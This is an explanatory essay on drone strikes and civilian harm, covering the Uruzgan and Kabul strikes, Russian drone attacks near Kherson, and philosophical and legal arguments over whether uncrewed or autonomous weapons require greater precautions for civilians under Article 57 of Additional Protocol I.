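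The attack killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated it, wrote that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the group was not an attacking force. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* also quotes his criticism of the command posts, which had failed to give the ground commander the evidence he needed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reported that McChrystal punished six officers.

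The drone crew, on the other side of the world and in no danger, was more eager to attack than the evidence justified. It was the helicopter pilots, exposed to fire from the ground, who noticed the women and stopped. One case cannot prove that danger makes people careful, and the pilots also had a closer view and noticed the women only after they had fired. But the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety by itself makes people patient.

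The Uruzgan strike also shows a problem with comparing drones and crewed aircraft. Helicopters fired the missiles, so a count based on which aircraft fired would attribute these deaths to crewed aircraft, even though false reports from the Predator drone's crew were a major cause.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport where crowds were trying to leave the country. Over the next few days, commanders received dozens of warnings of further attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

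General Kenneth McKenzie, who led American forces in the region, described the events of 29 August in a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published. As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped there and someone handed the men inside a bag. The Reapers followed the car as it picked up passengers and went to several buildings, including one with an aid organisation's office. Shortly before 11:22, the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time, American forces learned that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. In the afternoon, the men loaded items that the strike team took for explosives.

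At 4:51, the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had been all day. Two minutes later, a Hellfire missile hit it. The strike team had set the missile to explode inside the car to limit the harm to anyone nearby. The blast killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, along with two other men and seven children. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, said the children were aged 2 to 16.

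McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike" because the team had followed the car for eight hours, but also that there had been no time to study the target's "pattern of life" (who lives in a place and what they normally do). Both statements can be true, because the team had watched the car all day but had seen it in that courtyard for only two minutes. According to CBS News, the Air Force's inspector general found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch and that nobody had noticed at the time.

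The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributed the deaths to mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes). A rough calculation shows why watching for longer did not help. Suppose Kabul has 1,000 white Corollas, one of which carries a bomb, and a bomber is 50 times as likely as any other driver to stop at the suspect compound. Seeing a Corolla stop there raises the chance that it carries the bomb from 0.1% to about 5%. If bombers are also twice as likely as other drivers to load containers into the boot, seeing that raises the chance to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and the real team had other intelligence. But an innocent man's errands can look like a bomber's preparations all day, and each stop may make the watchers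 more confident even though it adds little evidence.

The team needed to look for evidence that could prove them wrong, such as signs of who worked in the office or whether children lived in the house. The inspector general recommended new procedures against confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike.

### Fear for someone else

In both Uruzgan and Kabul, the drone crews were safe but were trying to protect people who were not, so neither case is a fair test of how a force acts when it has nothing to fear. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the commander of the AC-130 gunship that had been covering the team in Uruzgan believed, as the gunship left, that the troops would be in more danger without it. In Kabul, a strike team in Qatar was following the car, but Janes reported that the ground commander at the airport approved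 the attack. His troops had been bombed three days earlier.

Protecting troops also changed the rules, because both attacks counted as self-defence. That let American forces act against an "imminent" threat, which under American rules does not have to be immediate. A drone crew can therefore be safe and still work under rules written for soldiers in danger. McKenzie said that future strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard and would allow more time to study the target. Margulies argues in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that some American units have relied too much on claims of self-defence, which let them avoid the stricter procedures for planned attacks.

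The actual danger to the troops differed between the two cases. In Uruzgan, the vehicles were 12 kilometres from the team. Even if they had turned and driven straight at the team at 40 kilometres an hour, they would have needed 18 minutes to arrive. The team could have waited ten minutes and the vehicles would still have been more than five kilometres away. McHale's investigation found no urgent need to attack.

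The decision in Kabul was harder. The car was three kilometres from the airport and could have reached it in under five minutes, and hitting it in traffic might have killed more people than hitting it in a courtyard. But troops had already closed the airport gates, which would have made an attack more difficult, and the car was parked where aircraft overhead could have kept watching it. Waiting even a few minutes might have let someone notice the child, but it would also have left a small chance of a much worse attack on a crowded airport. That risk made the decision to fire less careless than the one in Uruzgan.

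The inspector general found no violation of the law of war in Kabul, even though the team had been badly wrong. This supports Holder (2022), who used Uruzgan in *Compliance trap* to criticise the assumption that armed forces can protect civilians adequately just by breaking the law less often.

### Short-range drones in Ukraine

In the American cases, the attackers believed they were aiming at fighters, but in Russia's war in Ukraine, some attackers apparently knew they were not. Both armies use large numbers of short-range drones, which drop explosives or blow up on impact while an operator watches through an onboard camera. In January 2026, UN human rights monitors reported that these drones had killed nearly 600 civilians and injured more than 3,000 during 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. Most of the victims were in territory held by Ukraine, but Ukrainian drones also killed civilians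 in areas under Russian occupation.

A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in and around the southern city of Kherson. For months, drone operators had attacked people on foot and in vehicles on the Ukrainian-held side of the Dnipro river, and hit ambulances. The commission reported almost 150 deaths and found that the attacks were war crimes and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025, it reported the same pattern across a longer stretch of the front and concluded that Russian forces were driving civilians out of the area. Russia denies targeting civilians.

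A drone operator who follows a cyclist on a live camera and then drops a grenade on him can usually see clearly what he is doing. The monitors' totals surely include some attacks made by mistake, but the repeated attacks around Kherson are hard to explain as mistakes. Better cameras and more time to watch helped these operators find civilians, though the same advantages should help a careful crew avoid them.

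The operators' safety probably made such attacks easier. The enemy hunts drone operators near the front, so they are less safe than a crew in Nevada, but they are much safer than a pilot over the city would be. An air force would hardly risk a jet and its pilot to kill one person on a bicycle, but an army can send a cheap drone to do it. Geographical Imaginations summarises an essay on Gaza in which Ann Rogers makes a related argument about lawful attacks, that armed forces use drones more often because they are accurate and carry little risk. If a drone halves the chance that an attack will kill civilians but leads an army to make three times as many attacks, civilian deaths will rise by half.

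### Mistakes, haste and intent

The strike team in Kabul would presumably have held its fire if it had known it was targeting civilians, so those deaths were a mistake. But if the UN commission is right, the operators around Kherson knew their targets were civilians and attacked anyway.

Attackers sometimes make mistakes in haste, when they could have learned the truth by waiting but felt unable to wait. The American attacks in Kabul and Uruzgan were both partly hurried. In Kabul, a few more minutes might have let someone notice the child, and in Uruzgan, helicopters could have stopped the vehicles. Removing the danger to the attackers is most likely to prevent this kind of mistake, because someone who will not be hurt by waiting has less reason to shoot early, provided that nobody else will be hurt either.

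Extra time protects civilians much less when the attackers have already made up their minds. The Predator crew had three and a half hours and used them to dispute reports that children were present. Better training and letting the analysts speak directly to the team on the ground would probably have helped more. Making attackers safer does not protect civilians from deliberate attacks and may do harm.

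Armies could apply the same reasoning to the people the drones were protecting. If machines had been waiting in Uruzgan instead of soldiers and police, an attack by three vehicles would have threatened only equipment, and the case for firing on them while they were still 12 kilometres away would have been much weaker. That would not have worked in Kabul, where many of the people at risk were Afghans trying to reach a plane.

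## Does the moral duty grow when only a machine can be lost?

A soldier who holds his fire, or who walks up to a building instead of shelling it, may die as a result, whereas a robot that does the same may be destroyed. Several philosophers conclude that an army should take more care to protect civilians when it fights with machines than it could fairly ask its soldiers to take. They disagree about how much more, partly because losing a machine can still cost money, endanger soldiers or wreck a mission.

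### The argument from expendability

The argument has four steps:

1. An army must reduce foreseeable harm to civilians, even at some cost to itself.
2. Soldiers may limit the risks they take for civilians because soldiers' lives count too.
3. A machine has no life to lose.
4. So when an army sends a machine, that limit falls away, and the army must use the machine to do whatever it can for civilians at an acceptable cost.

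Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, gives the example of someone who might be a fighter or "a kid playing with a toy gun". Nobody can reasonably expect a soldier to walk closer to find out, because that would make him an easy target. A robot can go closer, and Wood writes that it "can and should be expected to incur more risks than a soldier". He considers this the most important point in favour of autonomous weapons, although he argues that they should not kill.

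Moving a robot closer helps prevent some mistakes more than others. The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out in *Robots and respect* (2016) that men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that a computer may struggle to tell a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. A robot standing next to a man could have a perfect view of his rifle and still be unable to determine whether he was a fighter. An army that is willing to lose the robot gets more time and a better view, but it still needs someone or something that can interpret what the robot sees.

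### Is it really soldiers' lives that limit the duty?

The argument depends heavily on its claim about why soldiers may limit their risks. Walzer held that soldiers need not take risks that are suicidal or that would doom the mission. The first limit doesn't apply to an uncrewed vehicle, but the mission can still fail.

Kasher and Yadlin ask soldiers to take the least risk for civilians, but even their doctrine fits the argument that the duty grows when only a machine can be lost. It puts soldiers' safety ahead of that of a militant's neighbours because soldiers are citizens. An uncrewed vehicle is not a citizen and carries no one to whom a commander would have to justify the risk. Nothing else in their ranking would put equipment ahead of the neighbours' lives.

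Luban noticed that their reasoning has an odd result even among humans. Many armies employ foreigners or private contractors. If citizenship entitles a soldier to put his own safety first, a foreigner in the same unit would have to take more risks for enemy civilians than the citizen beside him. Luban meant this as a reason to reject the ranking, but someone who accepts the ranking has even less reason to protect a robot than a foreign soldier, since a robot is neither a citizen nor alive.

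The denominator of Luban's risk transfer ratio is the extra risk to soldiers. If a robot does the close fighting and all the soldiers stay safe, that risk is zero and the ratio is undefined. The equal worth of lives then gives no reason to choose the distant attack. One of the US Army officers Luban consulted said that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. It would be strange to hold soldiers to that rule and then let an army treat a robot as more valuable than a civilian's life.

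McMahan holds that killing an innocent person is worse even than letting oneself die. If an army using a robot refuses to kill, nobody dies, at least not immediately. His exception for soldiers whom an army needs to win a just war might also cover a machine. When the attacker is a machine, some or all of each doctrine's reasons for protecting it no longer apply, but none of the doctrines requires an army to abandon a mission for no gain.

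Another claim is that a machine has no life to lose. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) describes an earlier argument of Sparrow's about robots complex enough to suffer. If their lives had moral value, sending them to war in place of soldiers would save nothing morally. That is a good reason not to build such robots for war, but it gives an army no reason to protect the drones it has now.

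### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armies have a duty to use drones. He based this on a principle of unnecessary risk, which *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes in full. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a method that does not violate the demands of justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. Such risk is acceptable only if it helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer method can.

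It follows that if an army is fighting justly and a drone can do a job about as well as a crewed aircraft, the army must send the drone. Olsthoorn describes an extreme case of the opposite choice. In the Second World War, the Japanese navy built Kaitens, torpedoes steered by pilots who had no chance of surviving, for only a small gain in accuracy.

Strawser's principle supports sending the machine but gives little guidance on how the machine should treat civilians. It mainly protects the person who receives the order. A commander could meet that aim by sending a drone to bomb from a great height, as long as no pilot was in danger. But the principle also requires justice, which rules out using the drone carelessly. Strawser wrote that protecting soldiers must not interfere with their "ability to act justly", so he cannot be read as permitting unlimited civilian harm for their sake.

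Olsthoorn also considers Walzer's demand that soldiers accept risk, which Walzer thought was the best evidence that an army seriously intended to spare civilians. A drone crew accepts none. But a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft, so refusing to use it "just to prove your valor" might put both pilots and civilians in more danger. Olsthoorn is right that proving valor would be a poor reason to refuse. An army can show its intention in other ways, for example by accepting the loss of aircraft to get a better look or by calling off attacks.

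Strawser did not extend his conclusion to autonomous weapons because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override the principle. Erich Riesen disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. He argues that armies should also spare their people unnecessary trauma and guilt, which drone crews can suffer even when they are physically safe. In his view, an army should therefore use autonomous weapons once they obey the laws of war as reliably as human-operated drones do on average.

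Riesen adds that losing a robot has "zero direct moral cost", so people might reasonably demand less civilian harm and surer identification from it. This seems to undercut his own standard, because if a robot can be more careful than a human-operated weapon, matching the average human-operated weapon isn't enough.

*Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection (2012)*, a reply to Strawser in the Journal of Military Ethics, goes much further and argues that a side that becomes safe enough may lose its justification for going to war and be left with only some kind of policing. Kasher and Yadlin said that police work allows no collateral damage, so on that view a robot could not attack at all if bystanders were likely to die. But a side that uses uncrewed vehicles may still face serious threats. Its towns may be under missile fire, for example, and using a robot against the launcher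 does not make the people there safe.

### How safe must a robot be for civilians?

Simpson and Müller wanted a standard for deciding when an army may use autonomous weapons at all. They borrowed the idea of a tolerance level from engineering, where it means how reliable something has to be. An engineer builds a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge stronger could do more good elsewhere.

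For some products, a single accident does not show whether the product is reliable enough. If one person hallucinates after taking a malaria drug, regulators still need to know how many others took it without trouble. Similarly, an autonomous weapon's tolerance level might allow it to attack one civilian by mistake for every 100 combatants. Governments would have to set the level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in approved conditions.

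Simpson and Müller wrote r₁ for the risk of wrongful death that civilians face from an army made up only of humans, and r₂ for the risk they face from an army that includes robots. They set two conditions:

- r₂ must be lower than r₁.
- r₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller had to answer the objection that it is unfair for soldiers to escape danger completely while civilians do not. They answered by considering four policies for a population of 20 million, in which each person faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. Without any policy, 40 people would die on average. The philosopher James Lenman devised policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller added the other two.

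| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than policy E, but it increases the risk to one million people fivefold. They could reasonably object that nobody should increase their risk for other people's benefit. Policy G makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others, so nobody could make that complaint about it. Policy H is fairer still, but no army can share a robot's benefits equally between its soldiers and the enemy's civilians. Simpson and Müller therefore compared robots to policy G. Robots are acceptable if they make civilians safer, even though they make soldiers safer still.

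This condition is stricter than Kasher and Yadlin's ranking requires. Their ranking gives no priority to an empty vehicle, but it does give priority to the soldiers the vehicle replaces. They could allow an army to use a robot that was somewhat worse for foreign civilians than soldiers would be, because it kept the soldiers out of danger. That reason would not justify letting the robot shoot early to save itself, since the soldiers would be safe either way.

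The requirement to beat a human army is easy to meet if that army is careless. In the building case, an army that bombs kills four civilians on average. A robot that killed three would meet the requirement, even if a more careful robot would kill only one. This is why r₂ must also be as low as feasible. If a robot shoots quickly to avoid damage when waiting would spare civilians, its designers have not made r₂ as low as they could.

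Taken literally, though, "as low as is technologically feasible" would oblige an army to spend any sum, and lose any number of robots, to reduce the risk even slightly. Simpson and Müller do not expect engineers to build every bridge for a flood that comes once in 300 years, and elsewhere they describe a duty to take reasonable precautions. They probably mean that an army should reduce the risk as far as it can at a reasonable cost. Neither this reading nor the argument from expendability specifies what cost is reasonable.

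### Sparrow's doubt about beating human soldiers

Sparrow doubts that an army should judge robots by whether they do better than soldiers. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard is perfection, because soldiers could always refrain from such killings, even if they often don't. He thinks sending a machine that will probably break the rules makes sense only to someone who cares just about the total number of deaths.

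Simpson and Müller have an answer to the point about totals, since they justify robots by arguing that civilians themselves face less risk, not by adding up deaths. Sparrow's example also involves deliberate or negligent killing, while a good robot might kill civilians only in accidents that its makers took every reasonable step to prevent, and no army can avoid every accident.

But Sparrow also objects to appeals to civilians' consent. Some writers have defended drones on the grounds that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred them to attacks by the Pakistani army. Sparrow replies that this consent is coerced, because people are accepting one danger under threat of a worse one. Choosing drones may be rational for them, but that does not justify the attack.

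The objection also applies to Simpson and Müller's comparison of robots to a dam that protects villagers from floods but has a small chance of collapsing. The council that builds the dam did not create the river, whereas an attacking army creates both the danger from its soldiers and the danger from its robots. If the army's cause is unjust, it has no right to impose either danger. If its cause is just and it would otherwise send soldiers, the lower risk from robots benefits civilians, whether or not they have consented to it.

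Sparrow's example shows that an army should not use its soldiers' record as a target for robots, especially when fear caused many of the soldiers' mistakes. At the imaginary checkpoint, soldiers shot at 999 innocent cars when they fired at once, but only 49 when they waited three seconds. A robot could wait without risking anyone's life, so one that shot at 500 innocent cars would do better than frightened soldiers but still shoot at 451 more than it needed to.

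Sparrow does not reject every use of autonomous weapons on these grounds. He thinks they may become very reliable at finding submarines, aircraft or tanks in a limited area with few civilians, where the targets are distinctive. Simpson and Müller give the similar example of robots that stop Russian armour from crossing into eastern Ukraine. Expendability matters less there, because the robot seldom has to risk damage to get a closer look at a person. It matters most in towns, where Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

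### Eggert: a permission made for human beings

A robot might obey the laws of war perfectly and still kill people it is wrong to kill. In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) notes that the law gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to fight. Russian soldiers in Ukraine, for example, may lawfully cause unintended civilian deaths if those deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Eggert thinks this is morally absurd, because no harm to innocent people is proportionate to an unjust goal.

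Eggert nevertheless thinks the law is right to be lenient with soldiers. Some fight under duress or because their government has lied to them. In battle, they can rarely tell who has done something to deserve attack, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives. None of this is true of a robot, so she concludes that this leniency should not extend to machines, and that even perfect obedience to the present law could allow "morally wrongful killing on a massive scale".

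Eggert considers the reply that a robot is only a weapon. On this view, the person who sends it may be as mistaken about the war as any soldier, and may have judged the likely civilian harm just as carefully. Eggert answers that a good reason for excusing human soldiers does not automatically justify harm by machines. That is true, but it does not show that none of those reasons apply when a machine does the harm.

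The reason based on self-defence disappears if nobody is in danger. This applies to remotely piloted drones too, although Eggert is writing about autonomous weapons. The reason based on ignorance is harder to dismiss, because a commander may not know who is in a building and a robot's cameras may not show it. It is also still hard to get warring governments to agree on whose cause is just. Eggert's argument therefore works better against a robot that kills civilians to protect itself than against one that kills them because nobody could have known they were there.

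Eggert suggests a separate, stricter body of law for autonomous weapons, which would let them harm people only when those people were overwhelmingly likely to be morally liable to attack. She admits that different laws for different weapons may be unworkable. She also suggests giving human rights law a larger role in war, letting autonomous weapons attack only objects, or letting them use only non-lethal force against people.

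Wood also favours non-lethal machines, on the grounds that robots are expendable. If a robot can move closer, aim better than a soldier and keep going under fire, he argues, it can usually put a fighter out of action without trying to kill him. It could, for instance, shoot him in the leg, and request human permission if killing seemed necessary. Wood quotes the engineer John Canning, who imagined a machine that would take a fighter's rifle and saw it in half.

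Wood accepts that a bullet in the leg can kill, especially if help is slow to come, and that his argument would fail if lethal robots had a large enough military advantage. His argument is most convincing when only the robot is in danger. But if a fighter is about to shoot a hostage, a robot that has to aim for the fighter's leg or wait for permission may spare the fighter and fail to prevent the hostage's death.

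### What is a machine worth?

Riesen's claim that losing a robot has no "direct" moral cost allows for indirect ones. Wood mentions two in footnotes. The money for a replacement could have helped someone else, and there may be some value in keeping a robot out of enemy hands. He thinks this value is probably less than that of a human life but does not try to work it out.

The robot may also be protecting soldiers. Suppose it leads a squad through a street, and taking more care over civilians raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. If the squad would lose an average of 0.5 soldiers by going on without it, the extra care leads to an average loss of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 soldiers. If the extra care also spares an average of 0.5 civilians, it spares about three civilians for each soldier lost. Luban would want the robot to take the extra care. Kasher and Yadlin might not, because they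 rank the soldiers' safety above that of foreign civilians. But if the squad can stop and wait for another robot, the soldiers are in no extra danger and even Kasher and Yadlin have no reason to object.

The objection about money depends on the prices involved. If the robot in the building case costs $200,000 and has a 60% chance of being lost, the expected loss is $120,000. Wood gives the price of a Hellfire missile as roughly $117,000, so a commander who fires one instead of risking the robot saves only about $3,000 on average.

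Even if bombing were free, the money saved by sparing the robot would rarely save as many lives elsewhere as the robot could. Suppose the army could save one life for every $5 million it spent on field hospitals. Then $120,000 would save 0.024 lives, while the robot saves three. The robot would have to cost $25 million before the hospitals saved as many. Even this calculation favors the objection, because an army that spares a robot does not usually spend the money on hospitals.

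Luban worries about counting a soldier twice, once as a person and once as a military asset. That worry does not apply to a robot, which is only an asset, but an army should still count only what the robot is likely to achieve. It should not count the mere possibility that a surviving robot will save hundreds of people next year, because one of the dead civilians might also have done so.

Luban also pointed out that when a missile destroys someone's home and possessions, it is a catastrophe for that person, even if nobody is injured. Few people would ask a soldier to accept a serious risk of death to save an empty house. With a robot, the choice is between the army's property and a family's, and the family did not choose to have a battle there. An army might reasonably owe it to the family to risk a cheap robot for their home, though hardly a $25 million one.

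The hardest objection is that losing the robot could mean losing the mission, and more civilians could die as a result. This part of Walzer's limit still applies when nobody is aboard. The reply is that the mission should count only if losing the robot would stop it, and then for no more than it would achieve. If the army has another robot in the truck, the mission may just take longer.

### The building with a cheap robot

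In the building case, bombing kills four civilians on average and a robot assault kills one, with a 60% chance of losing the robot. Suppose the robot costs $200,000, the army has several more, and the soldiers can stay well back. Sending it saves three civilians at an expected cost of $120,000, or $40,000 per civilian. The commander has no reason under any of the doctrines to bomb instead.

The duty continues once the robot is inside. The table lists ways of using the robot, and in each one it waits longer than in the one above. The last column compares each way with the one above it, and compares the first with bombing.

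| What the robot does | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of losing the robot | Cost per extra civilian spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at anyone who seems to be armed | 1 | 60% | $40,000 |
| Waits to identify each person | 0.5 | 90% | $120,000 |
| Waits even longer | 0.5 | 100% | Nobody extra spared |

The army should have the robot wait to identify each person, even though this will probably mean losing the robot. The army's duty ends there because waiting longer would spare nobody, not because the robot has taken its fair share of the risk.

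Spare robots also help when an assault fails. If one assault in four by the less patient robot fails and the commander then bombs, civilian deaths average 2 instead of 1. If he sends a second robot and bombs only if that fails too, the average is 1.5. The second robot adds an expected $30,000 in losses, or $60,000 for each civilian spared. Bombing after losing one cheap robot is therefore too hasty, unless the delay from a second assault would get people killed.

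### The building with the only robot

Now suppose the army has one robot and cannot get another for a week. Tomorrow the army must attack a second building that soldiers cannot reach. Bombing it would kill ten civilians, and a robot assault would kill two. If the commander uses the robot today, there is a 60% chance that it will be unavailable tomorrow.

| Plan | Civilian deaths today | Civilian deaths tomorrow | Total |
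|---|---|---|---|
| Use the robot today, and tomorrow if it survives | 1 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Bomb today and use the robot tomorrow | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Send soldiers today and use the robot tomorrow | 1, plus 0.5 soldiers | 2 | 3, plus 0.5 soldiers |

The 6.8 comes from a 40% chance of two deaths and a 60% chance of ten. If the choice is only between using the robot today and bombing today, and tomorrow's attack is certain, holding the robot back saves 1.8 civilians on average. This is a good reason to protect the robot, but if the chance of tomorrow's attack is below 62.5%, using the robot today saves more people on average.

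The people in today's building might complain, as under policy F, that they are in more danger so that others can be safer. But using the robot today would put the people in tomorrow's building in more danger, so the commander has to favour one group. In the table, the army's own bombs cause the deaths on both days. If the enemy would cause tomorrow's deaths instead, the commander would have an extra reason to use the robot today, because on McMahan's view killing is worse than letting die.

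The table also shows why having only one robot does not by itself justify bombing. The commander could save the robot for tomorrow and send soldiers today. He then faces the same choice between soldiers and bombs that he would face without a robot, and the doctrines still disagree about it.

Finally, suppose soldiers could reach tomorrow's building, but two would die attacking it without the robot. Using the robot today would then save three civilians and lead to an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 soldier deaths, or 2.5 civilians saved for each soldier lost. Luban's ratio favours using it today. Kasher and Yadlin's position would allow holding it back and bombing instead, but the reason would be to protect the soldiers who need it tomorrow.

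## What does the law require of an attacker with nobody aboard?

None of the doctrines supports a commander who bombs a building only to avoid losing a cheap, replaceable robot. Whether he has also broken the law depends mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and on how states interpret the word "feasible". The rules on self-defence matter too, because they affect whether his robot may shoot at someone who threatens only it.

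### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. It then sets out what people must do when they plan, approve or carry out an attack:

- Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
- Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.
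- Call off or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
- Warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit it.
- If several targets would bring a similar military advantage, choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

The United States has not joined the Protocol. But Schmitt, who then headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote that most of Article 57 reflects customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty.

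The Protocol does not define "feasible". States usually borrow a definition from a 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons, under which a precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the conditions the attacker faces. Those conditions include both military needs and humanitarian concerns. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, notes that Article 57 instead requires "all reasonable" precautions at sea and in the air. But attacks on targets on land must meet the "feasible" standard even if they come from a ship or an aircraft. An uncrewed boat therefore has to meet it when firing at a port, but not when firing at a warship in the open sea.

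### Can danger to soldiers excuse skipping a precaution?

Soldiers' safety is clearly a military consideration, so it counts in deciding whether a precaution is feasible, but there is dispute over whether it can settle the matter by itself. The US Defense Department's law of war manual suggested in 2015 that it could. Under the manual, if a commander found that a precaution would increase the risk to his own forces or to the mission, the precaution "would not be feasible and would not be required". Just Security's *DOD’s Unbalanced Stance on Precautions Against Harming Civilians* objected that this made "feasible" mean "risk-free".

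The article imagines an insurgent leader asleep at home with his five young children. A missile would kill all six at no risk to the attackers. A night raid would certainly kill the leader and spare the children, but there is a small chance that he would wake and attack a soldier first. Suppose five civilian deaths would not be excessive for such an important target. Under the 2015 wording, the commander could choose the missile without comparing the children's certain deaths with the small danger to his soldiers.

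Other military guidance gives attackers less leeway. British doctrine, which the article quotes, lets a commander consider risks to his own forces but says he may sometimes have to accept a higher risk to reduce harm to civilians. The HPCR Manual, a guide to the law of air and missile warfare, likewise concludes that excessive risks to aircraft and crews can make a precaution unfeasible, but that attackers must accept some risk. Even the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked commanders to weigh both the risks to their own forces and the risks to civilians when deciding whether to warn civilians of an attack.

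The critics have the better reading of the treaty language. The definition of "feasible" refers to humanitarian considerations as well as military ones, and the humanitarian ones would have no effect if any danger to soldiers, however small, always came first. The definition therefore rules out ignoring the children, but it does not specify how much risk a commander must accept to save them, such as a 1% or a 20% chance of losing a soldier. The Kosovo tribunal's committee called this question unresolved, and Bohrer and Osiel also found that international law offers no clear answer.

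The Pentagon has since revised its manual. Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* welcomed a much longer section on precautions, which includes some that American forces take beyond what the law requires. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) reported that the department added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets in July 2023. The 2015 sentence is good evidence of how far a powerful military was once willing to stretch the exception for its own safety, but not a reliable guide to current American policy.

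### Is the attackers' survival a military advantage?

Proportionality raises a different problem, because whether the expected civilian harm is excessive depends on what counts as "military advantage".

Suppose that destroying a command post would justify up to five civilian deaths. Bombing it would kill seven civilians, while a ground assault would kill two civilians and three of the attacker's soldiers. If destroying the post is the only advantage that counts, the bombing is unlawful. But if saving the three soldiers also counts, a commander might argue that the limit rises to eight civilian deaths, which would make the bombing lawful.

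The US manual allows a commander to count the security of the attacking force as part of the military advantage. Australia and New Zealand declared the same understanding when they ratified the Protocol. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol defined military advantage more narrowly, as gaining ground and destroying or weakening the enemy's forces.

The Protocol's wording is a "concrete and direct" advantage from the attack, which is narrower than the general benefit of keeping soldiers alive to fight. In the command post example, the three soldiers survive because the commander chose a bomb over an assault, not because the bomb destroyed the post. Counting their survival as part of the advantage would also let him use the same danger twice, first to reject the assault as unfeasible and then to justify more deaths from the bomb.

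Excluding soldiers' lives is harder when the target is threatening them. If a mortar is shelling a base, the main benefit of destroying the mortar is saving the people in the base. A sensible compromise would count the safety gained by destroying the target but not the safety gained by attacking it from a distance.

If the assault force were three robots, the commander would have to argue that saving them justified two civilian deaths beyond those the command post justified. That would be difficult even under the American view, unless losing the robots would endanger soldiers or wreck a later operation. The compromise would rule out the argument. Under it, he could still count robots that an enemy mortar was about to destroy, but only for their military usefulness.

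### Flying lower, waiting and going closer

Schmitt thought that drones raise very few legal issues of their own. A missile falls under the same rules whether it comes from a drone or a jet, and the argument over whether the United States could lawfully attack people inside Pakistan would have been much the same if it had sent special forces. But he thought the absence of a crew affects what is feasible. A drone's operators should make full use of its sensors and the time it can spend over a target. If a closer look would help to verify the target, he thought it reasonable for them to accept "somewhat greater risk" than the crew of a piloted aircraft would, but not necessarily great risk.

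An invented example shows where this makes a difference. An aircraft is following a truck that has a 10% chance of carrying six civilians instead of fighters. If they are civilians, a low pass would reveal this four times out of five, so the pass would spare 0.1 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.48 civilians on average. Suppose a piloted jet has a crew of two, each with a 50% chance of surviving if the jet is shot down.

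| Chance of losing the aircraft on a low pass | Expected civilians spared | Expected crew deaths in a piloted jet | Expected drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At a 2% chance of being shot down, the British approach would probably require even a piloted jet to take the closer look. At 60%, the jet's crew need not go lower, because more of them would die than the civilians they spared. Removing the crew makes the most difference in the middle row, at 20%. Lawyers could disagree about asking a crew to accept that risk, but it looks like the "somewhat greater risk" that Schmitt would accept for a drone.

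His view would also excuse the drone's operators from taking the 60% risk. That made sense for the aircraft he was writing about. In September 2010 the US Air Force had 174 Predators and only 54 Reapers, so losing one on every other low pass would soon have left troops without any. It makes less sense for a small quadcopter that costs a thousand dollars, because even a high chance of losing it matters little militarily. A better test seems to be one that considers both how likely the loss is and how much it would matter.

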